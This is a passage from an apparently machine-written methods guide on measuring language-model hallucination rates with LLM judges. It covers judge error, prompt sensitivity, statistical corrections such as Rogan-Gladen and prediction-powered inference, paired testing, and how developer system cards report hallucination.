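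Leniency also depends on how common hallucinations are. Take a judge that flags 80% of hallucinations and passes 98% of sound answers. If 400 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations, it passes 80 of those and flags 12 sound answers, so 87% of its errors are lenient. If only 50 contain hallucinations, it passes 10 and flags 19 sound answers, so 34% of its errors are lenient. A leniency figure from a difficult exam therefore shouldn't be applied to a product that rarely errs. Sensitivity (80% here) and specificity (98%) transfer better, and an evaluator needs both to correct a measured rate.

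### Rubrics, examples and rules

The detailed prompt in that experiment changed several things at once. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) instead added parts to a judge's instructions one at a time. Their benchmark tests models on questions about audio clips. Many of the questions have a false premise, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, works from a written description of the clip. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels for a sample of responses.

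They started with a basic prompt and first added a rubric for each question, describing what would make a response hallucinated or grounded. This produced the largest gain in agreement with people. Adding examples with human labels helped further, as it did for Tamber and colleagues' judge of summaries. Web search, which the judge could use only for questions about outside facts, changed little. Refining the prompt's rules clearly improved agreement again. The final judge matched the human label on 90.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.80, while two people agreed on about 94%, with a kappa of about 0.88.

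A rubric works partly by settling cases that a general instruction leaves open. Soi and colleagues give the example of a question about violin technique in a clip of solo piano. A rubric that requires the model to correct the question's false premise would fail the response "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", while a broader rubric would accept it as an honest admission of uncertainty.

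The refined prompt for factual questions includes similar rules. The judge may reject a claim based on its own knowledge, even if the search results are inconclusive. A wrong answer still counts as wrong if it is hedged with "likely". However, a response that rejects a false premise passes even if it then adds an incorrect fact. An evaluator with different priorities could reasonably reverse any of these rules and get a different rate.

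The gains in agreement would probably be smaller on new responses. Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and prompts by studying disagreements on the labelled responses, then measured agreement on the same responses. Annotators also saw the rubric on screen, which may have brought their labels closer to those of a judge that followed it.

The rating scale also affects a judge's scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten judges rate how toxic sentences were on four scales, then converted the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the discrepancy came from a scale of −3 to 3, probably because judges read 0 as "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Prompts that described every score reduced the discrepancy. An evaluator who asks for faithfulness scores should likewise define each level, and decide in advance which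 scores count as hallucinations.

### The same question in other words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how rewording a judge's instructions affects its answers when the standard is meant to stay the same. In one test, 25 judges assess whether each of 250 statements from TruthfulQA is accurate. Each judge answers two versions of the request, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?".

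Because verdicts also vary when the prompt stays the same, the researchers repeated each prompt and subtracted this ordinary inconsistency. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Same verdict, identical prompt | Same verdict, reworded prompt | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 1.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |
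| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 95.6% | 4.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 11.4 points |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% | 14.0 points |

Across the 24 judges that were consistent enough to measure, rewording the question changed an average of 5.7 more verdicts in every 100 than repeating it did.

A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on identical prompts can appear robust to rewording because it has less consistency to lose. DeepSeek V4 Flash seems almost as robust as Gemini, but its verdicts changed on 9% of identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran Claude Haiku inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty. Agreement fell to 91.0% on identical prompts and 90.0% on reworded ones. Rewording therefore appeared to lower agreement by only 1 point, although the judge had become less consistent on both kinds of prompt.

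Yes-or-no verdicts can also hide changes in a judge's confidence, because the answer stays "yes" even if confidence drops from high to barely sufficient. On a test that asked for coherence ratings from 1 to 5, rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 18.1 points. When the ratings were grouped into high and low, the drop was 7.4 points.

The 25 judges included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that each pair of prompts asked for the same judgement. An earlier, withdrawn version of the benchmark showed why that check matters. One of its prompts asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, and judges that answered both prompts in the pair correctly appeared to contradict themselves.

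### Five versions of a groundedness prompt

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects across 825 combinations of dataset, task, judge and prompt. For each task, a language model wrote four rewordings of an existing prompt, and people reviewed them. The researchers measured agreement among the ratings from the five versions with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and can compare more than two sets of ratings.

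Two of the tasks are similar to measuring hallucination. In the groundedness task, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports an answer. In the correctness task, the judge compares the answer with a reference.

| Judge | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.47 |
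| Average | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Agreement averaged 0.40 across all tasks, and groundedness was the steadiest. Judges that received the same prompt five times reached 0.89, and people who followed the reworded instructions reached 0.80, but both figures come from a mix of tasks and are only a rough guide to groundedness. The 0.89 also depends on a temperature close to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating one prompt gave only 0.39, so chance alone can cause as much disagreement as rewording.

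The kappa figures may exaggerate the problem for an evaluator who needs only a pass or a fail. Fleiss' kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. If both 4 and 5 count as grounded, that disagreement doesn't change the hallucination rate.

The rewordings may also have changed the standard slightly. Annotators rated how closely pairs of prompts matched in the task they asked for, and the average was 76 out of 100. Some of the groundedness prompts accept "reasonable inference" from the evidence, while another specifies "logical inference". If the guidebook page says that queues are longest in July and August, a judge could reasonably infer that the tower is busiest in summer, but that doesn't strictly follow. The prompts for overall quality differ more. One lists accuracy, depth and creativity among its criteria, and another lists clarity, usefulness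 and appropriateness. Some of the measured instability is therefore a sensible response to different instructions.

Subasic and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt changes how models rank. One judge scored four models with all five prompts, using 100 samples per task. For correctness on a set of reading questions, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of prompt comparisons, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranged from first to last. On one dialogue task, no position changed. The ranking test did not include groundedness, so it does not show how often rewording would change which of two models has the higher faithfulness rate.

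The overall-quality prompts produced the stable dialogue ranking, even though their average kappa was only 0.28. Correctness had a higher kappa but a much less stable ranking, probably because the models' scores were closer together, so a few changed scores could reverse the order of two models.

### Why equally good prompts disagree

Other results suggest that wording matters less. On three datasets with human scores, Subasic and colleagues found that the best of the five prompts improved the judge's correlation with those scores by only 0.00 to 0.02 over the original prompt. Judges were also more consistent on the two objective tasks (average kappas of 0.47 and 0.69) than on subjective ones (0.26 to 0.39). Soi and colleagues tried three versions of their judge prompt, got kappas of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.80 against human labels, and concluded that their judge is not overly sensitive to wording.

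These findings are compatible because two prompts can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If a judge gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 answers with each prompt, but makes its 20 mistakes on entirely different answers, the two sets of verdicts disagree on 40 answers. A comparison with human labels would still rate the prompts as equally good. If half of each prompt's mistakes are false alarms and half are missed hallucinations, the measured hallucination rates are also identical.

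Wording is therefore a bigger problem for a company that blocks individual answers than for one that only wants an average failure rate. The average moves when most of the changed verdicts go in the same direction. If six verdicts in 100 change and three go each way, the failure rate stays the same, but if all six go from pass to fail, it rises by 6 points. Stricter rules tend to produce such one-sided changes, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's detailed prompt did.

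### Combining several prompts

An evaluator can reduce the influence of any one wording by grading each answer with several prompts and combining the results. Subasic and colleagues compared ways to do this with five prompts. The table shows how well the scores correlated with human scores.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
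| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Consensus only | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Consensus, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The consensus rule keeps a score only if at least three of the five prompts produce it. It has the highest correlations, but it discards every answer without a consensus. On tasks with a rating scale, that was 41% of the answers, presumably including many of the hardest. The method in the last row also scores those answers, but it beats simple averaging on only one of the three datasets. Averaging is the safer choice for a hallucination rate that has to cover every answer.

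Using five prompts costs five times as much as using one, so Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which answers need more than one. They report that it cuts the average to about two calls per answer while recovering 86% of the decisions from full aggregation. They calculated that average as if 69% of all answers could stop after one call, but 69% is the share of stable answers that the classifier recognises. On rating scales, the paper found that the first score matched the consensus only 44% of the time, which would raise the average to about three calls. For yes-or-no verdicts, the original prompt matched the consensus 94.7% of the time, so extra prompts add little.

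Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from judging each answer several times rather than from varying the prompt's wording. They did not compare five prompts with five runs of one prompt. An evaluator could make this comparison on a few hundred answers, using a temperature high enough for the repeated verdicts to vary.

Combining prompts also doesn't remove a judge's general bias, because a lenient model is likely to be lenient with all five wordings. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, groups of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also vary, had 35% to 37% less bias than a single judge. Varying only the prompt reduced bias less. Subasic and colleagues found that mixing prompts gave more reliable scores than mixing models, but they were measuring consistency, and a judge can be consistently too lenient.

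An evaluator comparing two models can grade the same stored answers with each wording of the judge prompt and check whether the same model scores better every time. The evaluator can do the same with a strict and a lenient judge. Different evaluators may use different wordings, so each should publish its full judge prompt, including any examples and rubrics, with the rate it reports.

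## Correcting for judge error and testing whether a difference is real

A judge's mistakes shift the measured hallucination rate, but an evaluator can estimate this shift and correct for it. The evaluator compares some of the judge's verdicts with human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of hallucinations it flags) and specificity (the share of sound answers it passes). The corrected rate is still uncertain because the judged answers and the human labels are both samples, so a comparison of two models also needs a test of whether chance could explain the gap.

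### From the flagged share to the true rate

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers are hallucinated. The judge correctly flags some of these and wrongly flags some of the sound answers, so the observed rate *q* has two parts:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the false alarms that the judge would raise if every answer were sound gives

*q* − (1 − specificity) = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

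and dividing by the bracket gives the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models acting as judges. The paper measures accuracy instead of error, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Readers who count hallucinations need to swap sensitivity and specificity. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and hallucinated answers at the same rate.

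Tamber and colleagues published the figures needed for FaithJudge, their judge that sees annotated example summaries. It flagged 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries, a sensitivity of 81.3%, and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones, a specificity of 86.7%. J is therefore 0.68. If FaithJudge flagged 25% of a new model's summaries, the corrected rate would be

(0.25 + 0.867 − 1) ÷ 0.68 = 17%

With this specificity, the judge would flag about 13.3% of summaries even from a model that never hallucinated. Any observed rate below 13.3% therefore produces a negative estimate, although a true rate can't be negative. A small negative value can arise by chance, but a large one suggests that the error rates assumed for the judge are wrong for these summaries, and reporting it as 0% would hide that problem.

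The correction can also raise a rate. FaithJudge's false alarms and misses cancel out when about 42% of summaries are hallucinated, so it flags too many summaries below that rate and too few above it. This fits Tamber and colleagues' observation that FaithJudge flagged too few summaries by Command R, Mistral and Qwen, whose hallucination rates on the test articles were far above 42%.

These error rates don't apply to other passages, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones, which made both sound and hallucinated summaries unusually hard to classify. Suppose that on ordinary passages FaithJudge caught 90% of hallucinations and passed 97% of sound summaries. Correcting an observed hallucination rate of 10% would then give a true rate of 8.0%, whereas using the error rates from the difficult passages gives −4.9%.

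The judge's error rates also depend on what counts as an error in a summary. Tamber and colleagues left out the 151 summaries whose worst label was Benign or Questionable, and FaithJudge flagged 72 of them. If all 151 count as sound, FaithJudge's specificity falls to 72%, and correcting even an observed rate of 25% gives a negative estimate.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses a different correction. It multiplies the number of flagged tokens by the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are right), then divides by the detector's sensitivity and by the total number of tokens. This is exact if the precision was measured on text with the same hallucination rate, but precision changes with that rate. On the hard articles, where two-thirds of the summaries in the calculation were hallucinated, 92% of FaithJudge's flags were right. Using that precision for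 a model with 25% of its summaries flagged would give an estimated hallucination rate of 28% instead of 17%.

### When the judge makes different mistakes on each model

A judge's errors can reverse the order of two models if it makes different mistakes on each. In this invented example, the judge misses more of model A's hallucinations and raises slightly more false alarms on model B's answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
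|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations flagged, as a share of all answers | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Sound answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Observed rate | 18.0% | 19.5% |

Correcting each model with its own error rates recovers 20% for A and 15% for B. Correcting both with the judge's average sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.94) gives 16.2% for A and 18.2% for B, which still ranks them in the wrong order. A shared correction cannot fix a reversed ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides both by J, which widens the gap because J is less than 1.

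*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A shared correction widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were poor at grading Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

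*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five faithfulness judges, two OpenAI models and three trained detectors, on 11 human-labelled datasets. On summaries of media interviews, all five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but three underestimated every model's error rate and two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's largest error was 12.9 points by claim and 29.8 points by response, because one wrong verdict can change the label of a whole response.

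Judge error also varied between the models being evaluated. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models and by 0.8 points for large ones. Writing style may partly explain this difference. Judges tended to pass unsupported claims that reused the source's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. A model that paraphrases more could therefore have more of its supported claims rejected without making more errors.

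On average, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels about whether the difference between two models was statistically significant for 26% of pairs, and the best detector did so for 20%. When the human labels showed one model to be significantly better, no judge's results showed the other to be significantly better. This is some reassurance about large gaps, but each dataset covered at most six models, and most pairs were too close for the human labels to separate.

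Godbole and Jia also tested whether human labels for one model could correct the rates of five others. They compared the correction formula with adjusting the detector's threshold, which is the score below which it flags a claim. They set the threshold so that the share of claims flagged on the labelled model matched the human rate. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Material | No correction | Correction formula | Adjusted threshold |
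|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula increased the error on three of the four sets. The error rose most when the labels came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the lowest error rate, because that model produced too few unsupported claims to measure the judge's performance on them. With those labels, the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 points to 65.6. Adjusting the threshold helped on all four sets, but it requires a judge that gives a score, and it balances false alarms against misses at one model's hallucination rate. Godbole and Jia advise anyone who says that one system hallucinates less than another to check the judge on claims from both.

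### How uncertain a corrected rate is

A corrected rate needs a wider interval than a raw one, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. In Lee and colleagues' method, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n* + *p*² × sens(1 − sens) ÷ *h* + (1 − *p*)² × spec(1 − spec) ÷ *s*] ÷ J²

where *n* is the number of judged answers, and *h* and *s* are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in the human-labelled set. The published interval also includes small adjustments that make it more reliable when there are few labels.

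If FaithJudge flagged 25% of 1,000 summaries and its published error rates applied to them, the corrected estimate would be 17%, with a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval from 10% to 24%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 22% to 28% and exclude the corrected estimate. Judging a million summaries would only narrow the corrected interval to about 11% to 23%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 203 sound summaries to measure specificity.

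Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten sound and ten hallucinated answers as a pilot, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. For the FaithJudge example, their rule gives about five sound answers for every two hallucinated ones. The evaluator can't know which kind an answer is until someone labels it. Choosing answers by the judge's verdicts would distort the judge's measured error rates unless the evaluator reweights the answers in the calculation.

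Some published advice on sample size underestimates how many labels are needed. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels keep the interval narrower than 10 points, for a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. But the judge in that example passes only 30% of all answers, so the corrected accuracy is 0% and the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the judge had passed half of all answers, the same number of labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

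People could also estimate the rate from their labels alone, without the judge. This is often better than using the correction formula, especially for a model that rarely hallucinates. If the true rate is 10%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both for the formula to give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. If the true rate is 5%, it needs about 96%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

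### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the human labels with the judge's verdicts without using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the model's answers, measures how far the judge's rate differs from theirs on that sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the other answers:

estimate = judge's rate on the other answers − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

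A refinement called PPI++ trusts the judge only as far as its verdicts track the human labels:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

When the judge is useless, the weight λ (lambda) is close to 0 and the human rate stays almost unchanged. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers by the Paris assistant, and people label another 400 answers. They find hallucinations in 34 of the 400 (8.5%). The judge flags 26 of those 34, plus 24 answers without hallucinations, so it flags 12.5% of the sample.

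| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | 0.3 points, ignoring judge error |
| Human labels alone | 8.5% | 1.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 7.8% | 1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.0% | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.48) | 8.3% | 1.1 points |

The judge alone gives the most precise but least accurate figure. PPI++ does about as well as 600 human labels would, so using the judge saves a third of the labelling. This ranking of the methods matches Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), who prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples when the labelled answers are a random sample of the same output.

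When Lee and colleagues simulated a labelled set with a different error rate from the test set, prediction-powered inference became biased but the formula did not. The formula can use labels from a set with more or fewer hallucinations, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Since those often differ between models, labelling a fresh random sample from each model and using PPI++ is usually safer than reusing old labels.

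In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points under one judge and 13.7 under the other. The order was correct, but the true lead was only 4.8 points. Applying the formula to each model separately gave intervals about 100 points wide. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. If J is low or clearly differs between the models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for a method that gives a clearer answer.

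Estimating a hallucination rate of about 10% to within plus or minus 3 points takes roughly 385 answers per model with human labels alone. Adding a judge as useful as the one in the table reduces the number of human-labeled answers needed to about 255. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for smaller samples. It estimates the hallucination rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the labels. The estimate may be slightly biased, but it varies less from sample to sample. A version that treats the judge's confident and uncertain verdicts separately reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

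Small samples also make the usual standard errors unreliable, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If people find no hallucinations in 50 answers, the standard formula gives a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, but a model that hallucinates on 5.8% of questions would produce that result one time in 20.

### Testing a model against a limit

A buyer may only need to know whether a model's rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a threshold, which is the share of answers the judge would flag if the model's rate were exactly at the limit. They then lower the threshold to allow for chance variation in both the judged answers and the human labels.

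Suppose the limit on a model's hallucination rate is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. For a model at the limit, the judge would flag 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5%, or 13.5%, of answers. If the judge's error rates are estimated from 60 hallucinated and 340 sound answers, and it grades 10,000 more, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 11.6% of them. That corresponds to a corrected hallucination rate of 7.7%. This margin below 13.5% keeps the chance of approving a model at or above the limit to about 5%.

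Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods usually approve more of the models that deserve to pass. Their own test, however, shows whether false alarms or missed hallucinations are causing the difficulty, which helps in choosing a better judge.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models tested on the same questions tend to do badly on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question, then the standard error of those differences. This removes much of the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

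Suppose model A hallucinates on 120 of 1,000 questions and model B on 145, a gap of 2.5 points. Treating the results as separate samples gives a 95% interval from −0.5 to 5.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But if both models hallucinate on the same 90 questions, only A hallucinates on another 30 and only B on another 55. Pairing the results by question then gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 4.3 points, which excludes zero.

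A paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, because the two overall rates don't show how much the failures overlap. For the same reason, Wang points out that a leaderboard generally cannot give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison. Pairing the results and also averaging several answers to each question can reveal differences several times smaller.

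A paired test shows only whether the judge would find a gap on other questions like these. If the judge favours one model, the test can give a very confident wrong answer. People should therefore label both models' answers to a random set of the same questions, so that the evaluator can correct the gap itself:

true gap ≈ judge's gap on the other questions − (judge's gap on the labelled questions − human gap on the labelled questions)

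A bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data, gives an interval for almost any such calculation. Fiedler's version works as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from the judged set, allowing repeats, and keep both models' results for each question together.
2. Draw a new labelled set in the same way.
3. Recalculate the correction and the gap.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

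### Claims that come in groups

Errors cluster within responses, so claims from the same response are not independent. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 claims in each of 200 responses and finds that 10% are wrong. Treating the 4,000 claims as independent gives a standard error of 0.47 percentage points. If the correlation between claims in the same response is 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.2). The standard error is then 1.04 points, the same as for about 830 independent claims.

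Miller measured the same effect with questions that share a reading passage. The DROP benchmark has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of one Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. Multi-turn conversations and sets of questions about one document have the same problem.

A bootstrap should resample whole responses, documents or conversations instead of single claims. Collecting more responses usually improves precision more than checking more claims in existing ones.

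### When the human labellers disagree

All these corrections rely on the human labels being correct, but people also miss hallucinations and flag sound answers. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and annotators catch 90% of hallucinations but wrongly flag 3% of sound answers. Their measured rate is 7.4%. Prediction-powered inference will then move the judge's rate towards 7.4% instead of 5%, and adding more labels of the same quality will not correct this bias.

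Clearer instructions can raise agreement, both among human annotators and between them and a language model judge. *PRISM* (2026), a study of recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, had people mark recovered instructions that were invented. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.532 at first. It reached 0.746 on a second set, after the researchers clarified how to tell unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases. The annotators then settled their remaining disagreements to produce the final labels. The language model judge's agreement with these labels was 0.441 at first and rose to 0.705 after the researchers revised its prompt as well.

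Another approach uses models to point out errors that people might overlook. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave a verdict on every summary, explained it and marked the exact words they classified as hallucinated. People then decided the final labels. This may catch more errors, but a persuasive explanation can also sway the reviewer. If the same model later serves as the judge, its agreement with those labels may overstate its accuracy.

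It is safer to have two people label each answer without seeing the model's name, the judge's verdict or each other's labels, and then resolve their differences. The evaluator can repeat the whole calculation separately with each person's original labels. If one person's labels favour model A and the other's favour model B, the labelling instructions are too ambiguous to determine which model is better, and statistical correction cannot fix that.

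### Running a grid of protocols

An ordinary confidence interval is calculated from one protocol and doesn't account for how the result would change with another reasonable judge or prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included this variation, so the intervals should have been about two to three times as wide. Collecting more data made the ordinary intervals less likely to contain the right value, because they narrowed around the result of a single protocol.

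An evaluator can measure this variation by choosing several defensible options for each important decision and running every combination. The hypothetical example below has two error definitions, two judges and two denominators, which makes eight protocols. Model A attempts 95% of the questions, B 80% and C 90%.

| Error counted | Judge | Denominator | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
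| Unsupported | Strict | All questions | 14.0% | 11.0% | 21.0% |
| Unsupported | Strict | Attempts | 14.7% | 13.8% | 23.3% |
| Unsupported | Lenient | All questions | 9.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Unsupported | Lenient | Attempts | 9.5% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| False | Strict | All questions | 8.0% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| False | Strict | Attempts | 8.4% | 10.6% | 14.4% |
| False | Lenient | All questions | 5.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
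| False | Lenient | Attempts | 5.3% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

If a gap has to exceed 2.4 points for its paired interval to exclude zero, the evaluator can report:

| Conclusion | Protocols in which it holds | Protocols in which the gap is clear |
|---|---|---|
| A hallucinates less than C | 8 of 8 | 8 |
| B hallucinates less than C | 8 of 8 | 8 |
| A hallucinates less than B | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| B hallucinates less than A | 3 of 8 | 1 |

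A buyer can safely reject model C. The choice between A and B depends mostly on the error definition, since A has the lower rate in all four protocols that count false answers and B has the lower rate in three of the four that count unsupported ones. A's lower rate in 5 of 8 protocols does not mean there is a 62.5% probability that A is better, because all eight results come from the same answers and adding more protocols that count false answers would raise the figure.

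DeShong and colleagues set a strict rule of this kind for their two dental coaches. They would prefer one coach on a measure only if every local judge they had kept and at least one commercial judge showed a clear difference in its favour, and no judge showed a clear difference against it. The Granite coach led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but no measure met the rule. They describe their choice of Granite as a lean.

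The evaluator should choose the protocols before seeing the results and leave out any that are known to be poor, such as word overlap for long answers. Otherwise the evaluator could add or drop protocols until a favoured model won. The grid need not take much extra work, because the models answer the questions only once. The eight protocols above need only four rounds of grading, because the choice of denominator changes only the arithmetic.

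The evaluator can also have people label a sample under each error definition and correct both judges towards those labels, which should remove most of the difference between the strict and lenient rows of the grid. The difference between unsupported and false answers will remain. Messing suggests running a small pilot to see which decisions cause the most variation, so that the evaluator knows whether to add questions, judges or prompts.

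## Comparing deployed models and products

Most buyers start with the hallucination figures that developers publish, usually in a system card, which describes the tests a developer ran on a model before release. The latest cards from OpenAI and Anthropic use different questions and units, so buyers can rarely use them to tell whose model hallucinates less. The cards also mostly describe models, while customers use products that add search, instructions and safety filters.

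### What the latest system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measures how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart and warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use because these conversations are unusually prone to errors.

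Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience and reports a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones.

The table adds OpenAI's 2025 test of GPT-5 on typical ChatGPT prompts. "Not stated" means the card's hallucination section doesn't give the information.

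| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Conversations that users flagged for errors | Public AA-Omniscience questions | Typical ChatGPT prompts |
| Search | Not stated | Off | On |
| Unit | Response | Question | Claim and response |
| Judge | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's o3, with web access |
| Abstentions | Not stated | Score zero | Contain no claims to check |
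| Main result | Fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | Net score of 0.57 | 4.5% of claims, 4.8% of responses |

A net score of 0.57 could mean that a model answers 57% of questions correctly and abstains on the rest, or that it gets 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong and never abstains. Anthropic therefore also charts correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

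In the same card's automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, however, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to misrepresent files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Anthropic calls this input hallucination. It is a failure of faithfulness, whereas AA-Omniscience measures factuality. The audit is more relevant to a buyer who wants summaries of company files, although it produces a severity score out of 10 rather than a rate.

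The tests also change between system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has sections on false premises and missing context. The honesty chapter of the September card has neither, so readers can't compare those results across versions.

### How well OpenAI's grader agreed with people

For GPT-5, OpenAI had people check claims that its o3-based grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was true. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people.

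Disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with error rates of 4.5% to 12.9%. If the grader flagged more claims than the people did, more than half of the disagreements were claims that only the grader flagged, so it flagged over 12.5% of the sample. That would be well above the 4.5% it flagged for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The sample may have included more doubtful claims than usual, or more answers from weaker models.

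The 75% figure isn't enough to correct the published rates without separate counts of the claims that only the grader flagged and those that only the people flagged, preferably for each model. OpenAI's inspection gives some reassurance that the grader didn't miss most errors, but outside evaluators should also check a grader that comes from the same developer as the tested models.

### Which figures can go side by side

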